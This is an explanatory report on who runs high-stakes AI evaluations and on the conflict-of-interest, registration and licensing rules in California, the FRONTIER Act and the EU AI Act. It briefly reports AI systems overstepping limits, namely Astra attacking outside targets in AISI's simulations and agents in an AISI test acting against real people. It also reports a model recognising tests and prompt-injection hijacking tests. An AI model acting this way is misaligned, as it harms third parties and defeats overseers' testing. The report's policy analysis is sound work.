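# Who should administer high-stakes evaluations of AI systems: licensing and conflict-of-interest rules

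## Who tests AI systems now, and what depends on the results

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a set of tasks, scores what it does and reports the result. Many evaluations have modest consequences, such as those that researchers use to compare methods or companies use to advertise. A high-stakes evaluation is a test or audit whose result affects whether a developer releases a model, how it restricts the model, whether the developer is judged to have complied with the law, or who is liable for harm.

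The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows what can depend on a test result. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, grades its models against an internal rulebook, the Preparedness Framework. A model can reach the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and an operating-system kernel to attack in a laboratory, and offered it no ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, the model had a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The build it attacked turned out to lack some production defences, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. Because the model might reach that level, OpenAI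 had already encrypted the stored copies of it, monitored all its tool-using work and paused internal projects that did not comply.

### Capability tests, safeguard tests and compliance audits

The browser exercise was a capability test, which measures what a system can do at its best, so testers tend to switch off the system's protections. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran its capability tests on Astra with OpenAI's production filters disabled. For some of them, it used a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse dangerous requests in the usual way.

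A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections hold, so testers leave them on. SecureBio also ran this kind of test on Astra. OpenAI reports that the protected version refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. These scores don't measure how capable the model is.

In a compliance audit, the auditor compares a developer's claims and conduct with a stated standard, though statutes have their own definitions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe the most ambitious version, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a leading developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against the relevant standards. Such an auditor might read governance records and interview staff without giving the model a task. The auditor might also find that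 a company followed its own policy exactly, even though the policy was poor.

None of the outside examinations of Astra that OpenAI describes was a compliance audit. Some examined what the model tends to do unprompted, so they don't fit neatly into the other two categories either. Developers usually call these alignment tests. Their methods resemble those of capability tests, with the added difficulty that a model may behave better when a situation looks like a test.

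### Six roles, and who filled them for Astra

Any evaluation involves six jobs: owning the test (its tasks, scoring rules and the software that runs them), running it, choosing the evaluator, paying for the evaluation, publishing the result and acting on it. One body may do all six, or each may fall to a different body.

Responsibility for testing Astra differed across three sets of tests. OpenAI ran its own cyber tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, wrote a new test of whether the model would attack outsiders without being told to. ARC Prize, a foundation that measures progress towards general intelligence, ran ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and published the scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is not strictly high-stakes, because OpenAI did not base its risk levels on it, but it is a clear example of an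 outside organisation running a test it owns.

| Role | OpenAI's cyber tests | AISI's supply-chain test | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the instrument | OpenAI for some, outside researchers for others | AISI | ARC Prize |
| Runs it | OpenAI | AISI | ARC Prize |
| Chooses the evaluator | OpenAI | Voluntary collaboration; terms not stated | Not stated |
| Pays | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated |
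| Publishes | OpenAI | OpenAI, then AISI | ARC Prize; OpenAI also promoted the result |
| Acts on the result | OpenAI | OpenAI | No formal consequence |

Ownership of the tests is less clear-cut than the table suggests. OpenAI used several public benchmarks, but whoever runs a public benchmark can still change how it is scored. For SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, OpenAI judged the public grader inadequate, added an AI agent to check the cause of each flaw, and reported the improvement to the maintainer. It also set the pass marks for three new biology tests, using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus an empirical baseline for one of them. This may well have been reasonable, but it means OpenAI decided what score would count as alarming for its own model.

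ARC Prize had more control over its test. Before launch, it tried the games on about 500 members of the public and drew its human baseline from them. But a developer can still put pressure on a test from outside. In July 2026, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, which compared the official harness (the software that connects a model to the games) with one of its own. In September, ARC Prize reported Astra's results under two harnesses, its own neutral one and another that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, respectively. ARC Prize does not mention the July post in its explanation, so we can only guess whether the post influenced its decision to report both.

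The record has the least detail on who paid for the tests. OpenAI describes the outside tests without naming a payer or setting out a contract. ARC Prize reports that its two best runs cost $26,098 and $18,817, but not who paid. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* called the ARC-AGI-3 result third-party verification, which is accurate about who ran the test but doesn't address who paid for it. Clients normally pay contractors, and taxpayers fund a government institute, but applying this to any particular test of Astra is inference. The record is only slightly clearer on how the evaluators came to be involved. In September 2025, AISI described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on model security as voluntary collaboration.

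OpenAI published AISI's unflattering findings about Astra in its system card on 3 September, and AISI published its own account on 28 September. AISI had put the model in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. The model went after outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out using it. OpenAI's card does not make clear whether the company could review, delay or trim AISI's text, and outsiders cannot tell how many findings, if any, went unpublished. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

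A publisher can also correct its results after releasing them. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfiguration, and noted the change in a public log. A publisher has less control over how others report its scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many outlets, including The Next Web, set Astra's 99.9% beside an older model's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

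By OpenAI's account, every step from the test results to the launch decision took place inside the company. An internal safeguards report informed its Safety Advisory Group, the group made a recommendation, and the leadership determined that the protections were sufficient for launch. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out. OpenAI used ARC Prize's score for publicity, and the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, included praise from the foundation's Greg Kamradt. OpenAI thus had an interest in a high ARC-AGI-3 score, which was good publicity, and in a low cyber score, because a high one brought expensive restrictions (though it may also have appealed to customers who defend networks).

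### The other administrators

Developers run many tests themselves, and most of those in the Astra card were OpenAI's own. They also use contractors. Irregular, a security firm, gave Astra 226 hacking challenges from one of its own suites, and Astra solved 86. Gray Swan, which makes automated attack tools, measured how often hidden instructions in documents or web pages could hijack the model. Four other private firms, which OpenAI does not name, tried to break the model's safeguards.

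Non-profits do similar work. For the Astra launch, OpenAI and SecureBio both tested the model on virology questions that came from SecureBio. OpenAI reported a score of 55.78% on 322 of them, or 63.11% if every refusal counts as a success. SecureBio reported 57.8% on its own virology test after leaving out refused questions. The scores are close, and having two administrators makes it easier for readers to see how the scoring of refusals accounts for some of the gap.

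Governments have also set up their own institutes. Besides its work on Astra, AISI has published a joint assessment of the Kimi K3 model with CAISI, its American counterpart, and belongs to an international network that compares methods. Who administers a test matters partly because the test can do damage, even when a public body runs it. In July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some of the agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off.

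Audit and assurance firms also test AI systems, often for businesses that use AI rather than the companies that train the largest models. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from Fathom, which argues for independent assurance, draws on interviews with several of these firms. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, described a car-industry client worried that an AI assistant would distract drivers. No benchmark covered that, so her company had to come up with a test. She also said she always works with the client to define a good result. That seems hard to avoid for an unusual product, but it gives the party being assessed a say in the pass mark.

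### Kinds of conflict

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when a financial, employment or other tie could reasonably be expected to sway their judgment, even if they do nothing dishonest.

Dependence on fees is a familiar conflict of interest, because a firm that displeases its client may lose the next contract, and a client with a choice of firms can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent clients from shopping for lenient firms, and call for urgent work on other ways of paying for assessments. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, told Fathom that a paid assessor will always face a perception of lost impartiality. The four unnamed firms that attacked Astra's safeguards had longstanding relationships with OpenAI. OpenAI presents this as an advantage because returning testers know its policies and improve their methods over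 time, but the relationships also bring the firms repeat business. The four firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but an outsider can't tell from that result alone whether the safeguards were strong or the testers were lenient.

If an evaluator's staff own shares in a developer, they stand to profit from a good report. Financial auditors are not allowed to audit a company in which they have a stake, but Fathom says that AI assurance has no equivalent rules yet.

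Self-review means assessing work that one designed, built or advised on. The clearest example is a developer testing its own model. OpenAI trained Astra, wrote many of the tests, and used an earlier OpenAI model to search Astra's reasoning for signs that it was gaming its overseers. An outside firm also reviews its own work if it helps design a safeguard and later certifies that it works.

Evaluators with no money at stake can still be biased if they hope to work for the developer, or if they used to work there and are judging old colleagues' work. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. The group includes staff of Apollo Research and METR, which test frontier models, so the proposal would bind some of the people who made it.

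Evaluators' dependence on developers for access gets less attention than their dependence on fees, but the Astra record documents it better than any other kind of dependence. Apollo Research, which looks for strategic deception in AI systems, had three days with the model. It did not have access to the previous model's chain of thought (the written reasoning that precedes an answer), so for some measures it had to compare Astra with an older model. In 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning showed that it recognised a test. Apollo concluded that, given the limited time and the high rate of test awareness, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. AISI also ran short of time and could not complete one planned group of tests. Public funding does not reduce this dependence, because a developer that dislikes an evaluator can still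 offer it less time or more limited access, or not invite it back. Evaluators depend much less on developers for access to open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI has tested two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The owner of a test gains standing, and sometimes income, when others use the test and believe the scores, so it may be slow to say that the test is flawed or out of date. Fathom notes that evaluators often build the tests they administer, so this interest is common. It doesn't always affect what owners say about their tests. After Astra's near-perfect score, ARC Prize declined to call the model a general intelligence and stressed that its own games have a narrow, closed format.

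Few evaluators avoid all of these. "Being a purely independent evaluator is nearly impossible," Chowdhury told Fathom, and she attributed this to the immaturity of the field.

### Registration, certification, accreditation and licensing

Proposals to address conflicts of interest or incompetence often rely on some form of official recognition, and people confuse the names of the different forms.

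Registration puts a person or business on an official list. For example, someone who opens a café in England registers it with the local council, which cannot refuse. The council then knows where to send an inspector, but registration doesn't show that the owner can cook.

Certification is a formal statement that a product, person or process meets a standard. Fathom gives the example of the UL safety mark on a toaster. A shop may be able to sell a toaster without the mark, depending on local law and on what its insurers and customers accept.

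In accreditation, an authorised body confirms that an organisation is competent to carry out specified assessments. For example, an accreditation body inspects a medical laboratory and approves its ability to analyse blood samples, but does not approve individual patients' results. For AI, the accreditation body would check the evaluator's competence and leave the evaluator to judge the model.

A licence gives someone permission to do something that is otherwise illegal, such as driving. American states license certified public accountants in a similar way. Because licensing keeps people out, it is the strongest of these tools and does the most obvious harm if the examiners test the wrong skills. Job titles don't reliably show which tool is in use; an American "registered nurse", for example, holds a licence.

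Fathom found that buyers of AI assurance rely mostly on reputation and personal networks. Shea Brown, who founded the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can't really tell who is able to do the work. He said he would build an accreditation system first, though his own firm would presumably be among the applicants.

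## What American laws and bills require of AI auditors

California has chosen registration over the accreditation system that Brown would build first. The state enacted two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from certain work, and SB 813 will let the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI developers or their systems. In Illinois, SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would go further than any of these by making the largest developers hire a federally licensed assessor, but neither chamber has voted on it.

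Summaries of these measures can be badly out of date. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking service, shows the enacted text below a description of an older version, which would have created a state commission to run the scheme. The final law creates no commission. The table follows the enacted text of the two California laws and the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026.

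| | AB 1405 | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Registered auditors | Anyone, but only designated auditors are IVOs | A third party with demonstrated competence | A licensed IVO |
| Permission needed? | Yes, registration, without a test of competence | No | No | Yes, a federal licence |
| Barred ties | Interests likely to impair independence; self-review; staff who recently worked on the subject for the auditee | Fees that depend on the result; dependence on the assessed party, or control by it | A financial interest in either direction; fees that depend on the result | Left to regulations, which must ensure independence from the AI industry |
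| Who chooses and pays | No rule; reasonable fees allowed | No rule on choice; the assessed party may pay market rates | The developer | The developer chooses; no rule on fees |
| Who receives the report | The auditee | No rule for audit reports | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to officials | The government and the developer at the same time; the public sees a redacted copy |
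| Sanction | Removal from the register; referral to the Attorney General | Suspension or loss of designation | Fines on the developer of up to $1 million per violation per day | The same fines on the developer; the IVO can lose its licence |
| Start | 1 January 2029 | Agency must publish its rules by 1 January 2028 | One year after enactment | One year after the first suitable IVO gets a licence |
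| Status, December 2026 | Enacted | Enacted | Bill in a House committee, under revision | Bill in a House committee, under revision |

### California's register

Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. To register, an auditor must submit its name and contact details, the California laws it audits against, any certifications or accreditations it holds, and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It must also submit a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes all this with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

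AB 1405 sets no examination or minimum experience for auditors, and it doesn't tell the agency to check whether the operating procedure is any good. This light entry check is typical of a register, but as with a licence, an auditor that loses its place on the register also loses the right to do the work. The competence requirements apply once an auditor is at work. The firm must assign a team that collectively has the necessary skills, and must follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist. Developers and testers of frontier models keep changing their methods, so an auditor of these models could often argue that no appropriate standards exist.

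Auditors may not take a job if they have a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a tie, so the developer can still choose and pay its auditor.

The bar on self-review has no time limit. A firm that materially designed, developed, implemented or operated something for the auditee may not conduct an audit that requires it to evaluate that work. If a firm built a developer's misuse filter in 2027, it still could not audit the filter in 2032. The rule's reach will depend heavily on how "materially" is interpreted, since a firm that only commented on a draft design could argue that its contribution was not material. The rule also doesn't seem to cover an evaluator that applies its own benchmark to a client's model, because it did not build the benchmark for that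 client. Neither California law nor the FRONTIER Act names ownership of the test as a conflict.

Under the rule on recent employees, a firm may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked for the auditee in a job that involved material responsibility for the audit's subject or material participation in it. The firm can still do the audit with other staff, including people who recently worked in an unrelated part of the company.

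Moving from an auditor to a developer is much easier. An earlier draft barred auditors from accepting employment with the auditee for 12 months after finishing an audit, but the final text lacks this ban. An individual may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit, but can start talks the day after it ends. Brundage and colleagues proposed two cooling-off periods, and California kept only the one for people who have left a developer.

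A registered auditor that holds a California accountancy licence counts as meeting the independence rules if it follows its profession's standards, including the code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Its reports count as meeting the content rules on the same condition, as long as they address the subjects the law requires. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. Unlike other AI auditors, accountants thus answer to a regulator that already has investigators and procedures. But an accountancy licence is evidence of skill in accountancy rather than AI, and accountants who follow their profession's standards are also treated as meeting the rule that the audit team must know its subject.

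An auditor must give the auditee a signed report covering the scope, the results, any deficiencies and the limits of the audit, including gaps in access. The auditor does not have to send the report to the agency or publish it. The agency may investigate when it receives a complaint, and the law protects auditors' employees who complain. But outsiders who never see a report will struggle to spot a bad audit.

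### Is a capability test a covered AI audit?

The ban on unregistered work applies only to a covered AI audit, which assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. A pure capability test doesn't clearly fit that definition. Irregular's hacking challenges for Astra, for example, measured the model's abilities and did not show whether OpenAI had obeyed any statute.

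There is an argument for including such tests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which describes how they handle severe risks. If a developer's framework promises a capability test before every release, the test becomes a process that the developer needs for compliance. But an outside firm that runs the test carries out that process, whereas the law covers people who assess it. An auditor that reran the test to check the developer's reported score would have a much harder time claiming exemption.

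Safeguard tests are harder to classify. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is a system the developer has implemented for a model. If the developer promises the filter in its framework, someone who tests whether it works is arguably assessing a system necessary for compliance, even if the job is called red-teaming in the contract.

On the most natural reading, AB 1405 does not cover a stand-alone capability test, and the agency could settle the harder cases by regulation. If that reading holds, the law's independence rules will not apply to some of the tests that matter most to a release decision. A firm with a large consulting contract with a developer could run that developer's pre-release cyber tests without having to register. Researchers who download an open-weight model and test it for their own paper are even less likely to be covered, because the law defines an AI auditor as someone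 who assesses a system on behalf of a third party.

### Voluntary designation under SB 813

SB 813 imposes duties on the Government Operations Agency and on auditors that apply to be designated as IVOs. No developer has to hire an IVO, and auditors can work without the designation. By 1 January 2028, the agency must develop application requirements, criteria for designation and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. Applicants will have to demonstrate competence and set out the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. Designation therefore includes a review of fitness, which AB 1405 lacks, and it resembles accreditation more than licensing.

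An IVO may charge the party it assesses reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. For example, it could charge a flat $500,000 if that is the going rate, but not $300,000 plus another $200,000 if the model passes. The rule does not address an assessor's incentive to favor a client in the hope of being hired again the next year.

SB 813's other minimum criteria are broad. The agency must consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts of interest, employs people with enough technical expertise, and is independent of the party it assesses in its operations and management. Unlike AB 1405, SB 813 does not expressly bar self-review or recent employees, though the agency could add these bars. The agency must first convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will have a say in the criteria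 for its own assessors.

One reason for a developer to use an IVO is that the audit could help it defend against a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could show a jury the audit as evidence of care, but could not use it to end the case. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding, but the law does not require it to give them its findings about any developer.

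The text is unclear on whether a firm that only tests capabilities could become an IVO. By definition, an IVO is an AI auditor, and an AI auditor conducts covered audits. But under another clause, an IVO can register with the agency without auditing compliance with state law. The agency will have to reconcile these provisions when it writes the application rules.

Neither California law requires developers to commission an audit. Illinois SB 315 does, starting in 2028, a year before California's ban on unregistered auditors begins. That ban may never apply to the Illinois audits. AB 1405 refers to "state law" without naming the state, but its registration form calls for a list of California laws, which suggests it means California law. If so, an auditor who does only Illinois audits would have no reason to register in California.

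### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts developers by size. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large frontier developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Both groups would need a yearly compliance audit, and very large developers would also need an IVO.

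The compliance audit checks only whether the developer has substantially followed its own published framework. The auditor needs no licence, but it must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The report must list the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, but the bill does not expressly disqualify people who have them.

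The developer would have to give the auditor timely access to the records, staff and systems the auditor needs. The developer could forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These limits protect trade secrets but make it harder for an auditor to defend an unwelcome finding later.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to federal officials and any state attorneys general who have opted in. A separate, overlapping clause requires the developer to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of any document it publishes with redactions, so the department would apparently receive both versions.

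### The licensed assessment

An IVO would have the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and protections are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if they mitigate risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in certain listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An IVO might have to weigh the value of a coding model to millions of users against a small chance that it will enable a catastrophic cyberattack. The bill provides no method for this, and applicants for a licence would propose their own.

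A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licences. Before granting one, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. This is broader than requiring independence from one client, and it will be difficult to reconcile with the business model, since very large developers would retain the IVOs. The ban on fees that depend on the result appears only in the section on compliance audits, so the Under Secretary would have to extend it to IVOs by regulation.

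The duty to retain an IVO would begin one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on the work. If no IVO qualifies, the duty would never begin. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

An IVO must report at least every six months and submit each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. In a compliance audit, the developer reads the report first and has a month to prepare redactions and a response. Simultaneous submission would prevent the developer from withholding a bad report, or pressing for softer wording in the final report, before officials saw it. The developer could still apply pressure earlier, because the bill doesn't stop an IVO from showing its client a draft.

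If a report arrived on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to tell the IVO how it planned to respond to its recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan was adequate. By 31 March, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a report including this opinion. The bill does not expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations, and the government could halt a model only in response to an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill when it was introduced, but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

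### How an IVO could lose its licence

The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on finding any of six grounds. These include finding that the plan the IVO submitted with its application is materially misleading or inaccurate, or that the IVO has departed from the plan badly enough to impair its work. The grounds also include a change that compromises the IVO's independence from the industry and a failure to meet its obligations under the Act. An IVO can also lose its licence if technology has made its methods obsolete, even if it has followed them faithfully.

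The remaining ground for revoking a licence depends on outcomes. If a model that an IVO has verified fails to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk, the IVO loses its licence, however careful its work, unless it can show that it identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal or neglect to apply that remedy.

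This gives an IVO a strong reason to investigate thoroughly, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness, since a warning on file could save its licence. Officials might then receive long reports in which the serious problems are hard to find. The requirement that the recommended remedy be adequate limits this tactic somewhat, because a vague warning would not be enough.

Revocation matters more because the bill shields IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The exception is death or serious physical injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill's civil fines for breaches of the IVO section apply to developers, not IVOs. Fathom, which developed and promotes the IVO model, describes the verifiers as "accountable for real-world outcomes", but the bill would hold them accountable mainly through the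 risk of losing their licence.

### The bill in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte, a California Republican, released with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on 4 June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the draft ran to 269 pages and could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. The safety provisions became a stand-alone bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

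The prospects changed when Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan published a section-by-section outline on 19 November, but the full text was still not available ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ted Lieu, an incoming member of the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill that Congress does not pass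 before the new session opens in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits. Illinois SB 315 seems vulnerable because it requires developers to obtain audits. AB 1405 and SB 813 are more likely to survive, because AB 1405 regulates auditors and SB 813 imposes no obligations on developers. The biggest change in Trahan's outline is that a state law would stand if it protects people more than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. This could be hard to judge for auditing, because a state might require more frequent audits but have weaker conflict-of-interest rules.

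The June draft and the July bill are easy to confuse. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that on 1 December Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticised the bill's three-year limit on state laws. That three-year term comes from the June draft, and the July bill's limits on the states have no expiry date.

### One evaluator under three texts

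In this hypothetical case, it is 2030 and Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced. Castor, a very large frontier developer, offers a flat fee to Tern, a firm that tests AI models, to audit whether Castor has followed its safety framework. The framework sets cyber thresholds and covers Castor's system for detecting misuse. Eight months ago, Tern hired an engineer from Castor who had helped write those thresholds. Tern also has a $600,000 consulting contract to improve the detection system.

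Under AB 1405, Tern can register without listing its clients or its employees' past jobs, because the form doesn't require them. Tern may not assign the engineer to the audit for another four months, since she worked on the subject of the audit within the past year, but it can send someone else. The consulting contract is a bigger obstacle, because Tern materially designed part of the detection system. It cannot conduct an audit that requires it to evaluate that system, even if it ends the contract.

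Castor might respond by removing the detection system from the audit's scope. That would avoid the self-review bar, but Tern would still have to decide whether an ongoing $600,000 contract could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Tern would initially make that decision itself, and the agency might review it only if somebody complained. If Tern were a licensed accounting firm, it would apply its profession's standards instead of the state's list.

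SB 813 would not prevent Tern from taking the job, because Castor doesn't need an IVO. If Tern wanted the designation anyway, the agency would consider how Tern handles conflicts of interest and whether it depends on Castor. A $600,000 contract might be most of a small firm's income or a minor account at a large one, and the agency could reasonably treat them differently. The engineer's history would not disqualify Tern unless the agency had added a rule about recent employees. The bill would allow the flat fee if it were at market rates.

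The federal compliance audit might be the easiest for Tern to get. The FRONTIER Act bars a financial interest between auditor and developer but doesn't define "financial interest". Tern can proceed if the term means ownership, but not if it includes a continuing contract. The engineer may work on the audit immediately if the report names her and discloses the conflict. Castor could redact that passage from the published version if it found a lawful ground, so readers might not learn about the conflict.

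Tern would have much more trouble becoming Castor's IVO. To get the required licence, it would have to report its sources of funding, examine the ties of its staff and leadership, and demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. Its application would probably be rejected because of the consulting contract, although the regulations that would decide this don't exist yet. If Tern got a licence first and signed the contract afterwards, the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on finding that the contract compromised Tern's independence. Working as a subcontractor to another IVO wouldn't avoid the problem, since subcontractors must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules for the work they do.

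## Accreditation in Europe, Britain and international standards

The FRONTIER Act would have an American official examine each applicant for a licence. European governments usually rely on a chain of accreditation instead, as they do for medical devices and laboratories.

A software company that wants proof that it manages its AI work properly can hire a certification body, often a private firm, to audit it against a standard, which is a document that lists what such a company should do. A common choice is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks through which an organisation runs its AI projects. If the company passes, the certification body issues a certificate. A national accreditation body, which in Britain is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), will already have examined the certification body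 against a different standard by reviewing its procedures and its auditors' qualifications and watching some of the auditors at work.

The company pays the certification body, which pays the accreditation body. Accreditation therefore keeps the developer-pays arrangement but adds a supervisor over the paid assessor. The supervisor can tell if an auditor skipped a step in the standard, but has much less basis for judging an audit if nobody has yet agreed what the steps should be.

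### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a government decision to this chain. A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has approved to check whether products comply with EU law. Applicants must describe the assessments and types of AI system they claim competence in. They must also attach an accreditation certificate "where one exists", according to *Article 29 Application of a conformity assessment body for notification*, a page on which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces part of the Act. Accreditation is therefore the normal route to notification, but not the only one. Notification works like a licence for this job, because a developer that needs a notified body's approval can't get it from anyone else.

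The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the developer it assesses, of that developer's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The organisation, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They must also avoid any activity, particularly consultancy, that might conflict with their independent judgement.

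This is stricter than California's AB 1405, which bars auditors from reviewing their own work but lets them build systems for other clients. If Tern, the hypothetical firm with a $600,000 consulting contract, had been helping to design a high-risk system, it could not become a notified body by assigning different staff. But Article 31 is less strict about former employees, because it sets no waiting period for an assessor who has just left a developer. It also has no rule on fees.

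A notified body must always have enough technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI. It can subcontract work, but needs enough expertise of its own to judge what the subcontractor did. It must also carry liability insurance unless its government takes on the liability. If there are later reasons to doubt a body's competence, the Commission investigates where necessary (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*).

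### Which systems need a notified body

Most uses that the Act lists as high-risk don't need a notified body. Much depends on harmonised European standards, because developers who follow them are legally presumed to comply.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system, if the developer has fully applied harmonised standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers | 2 December 2027 |
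| Biometric system, if the standards are missing or the developer has not fully applied them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems for critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration or justice | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Depends on the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |

Under the EU AI Act's rule for "internal control", reproduced by activeMind.legal, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its own compliance. The developer of a biometric system that needs outside approval can choose any notified body, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, so it can shop around. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

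The dates in the table come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products. When it proposed the delay, the European Commission blamed, among other things, two problems in the accreditation chain: the slow designation of assessment bodies and the lack of harmonised standards.

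The official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also lets notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI in them, if they have shown that they meet the main independence and competence rules. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. But a manufacturer doesn't have to hire a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the product's own law allows manufacturers that follow harmonised standards to assess their products themselves, the manufacturer can do so, provided it has also followed standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements.

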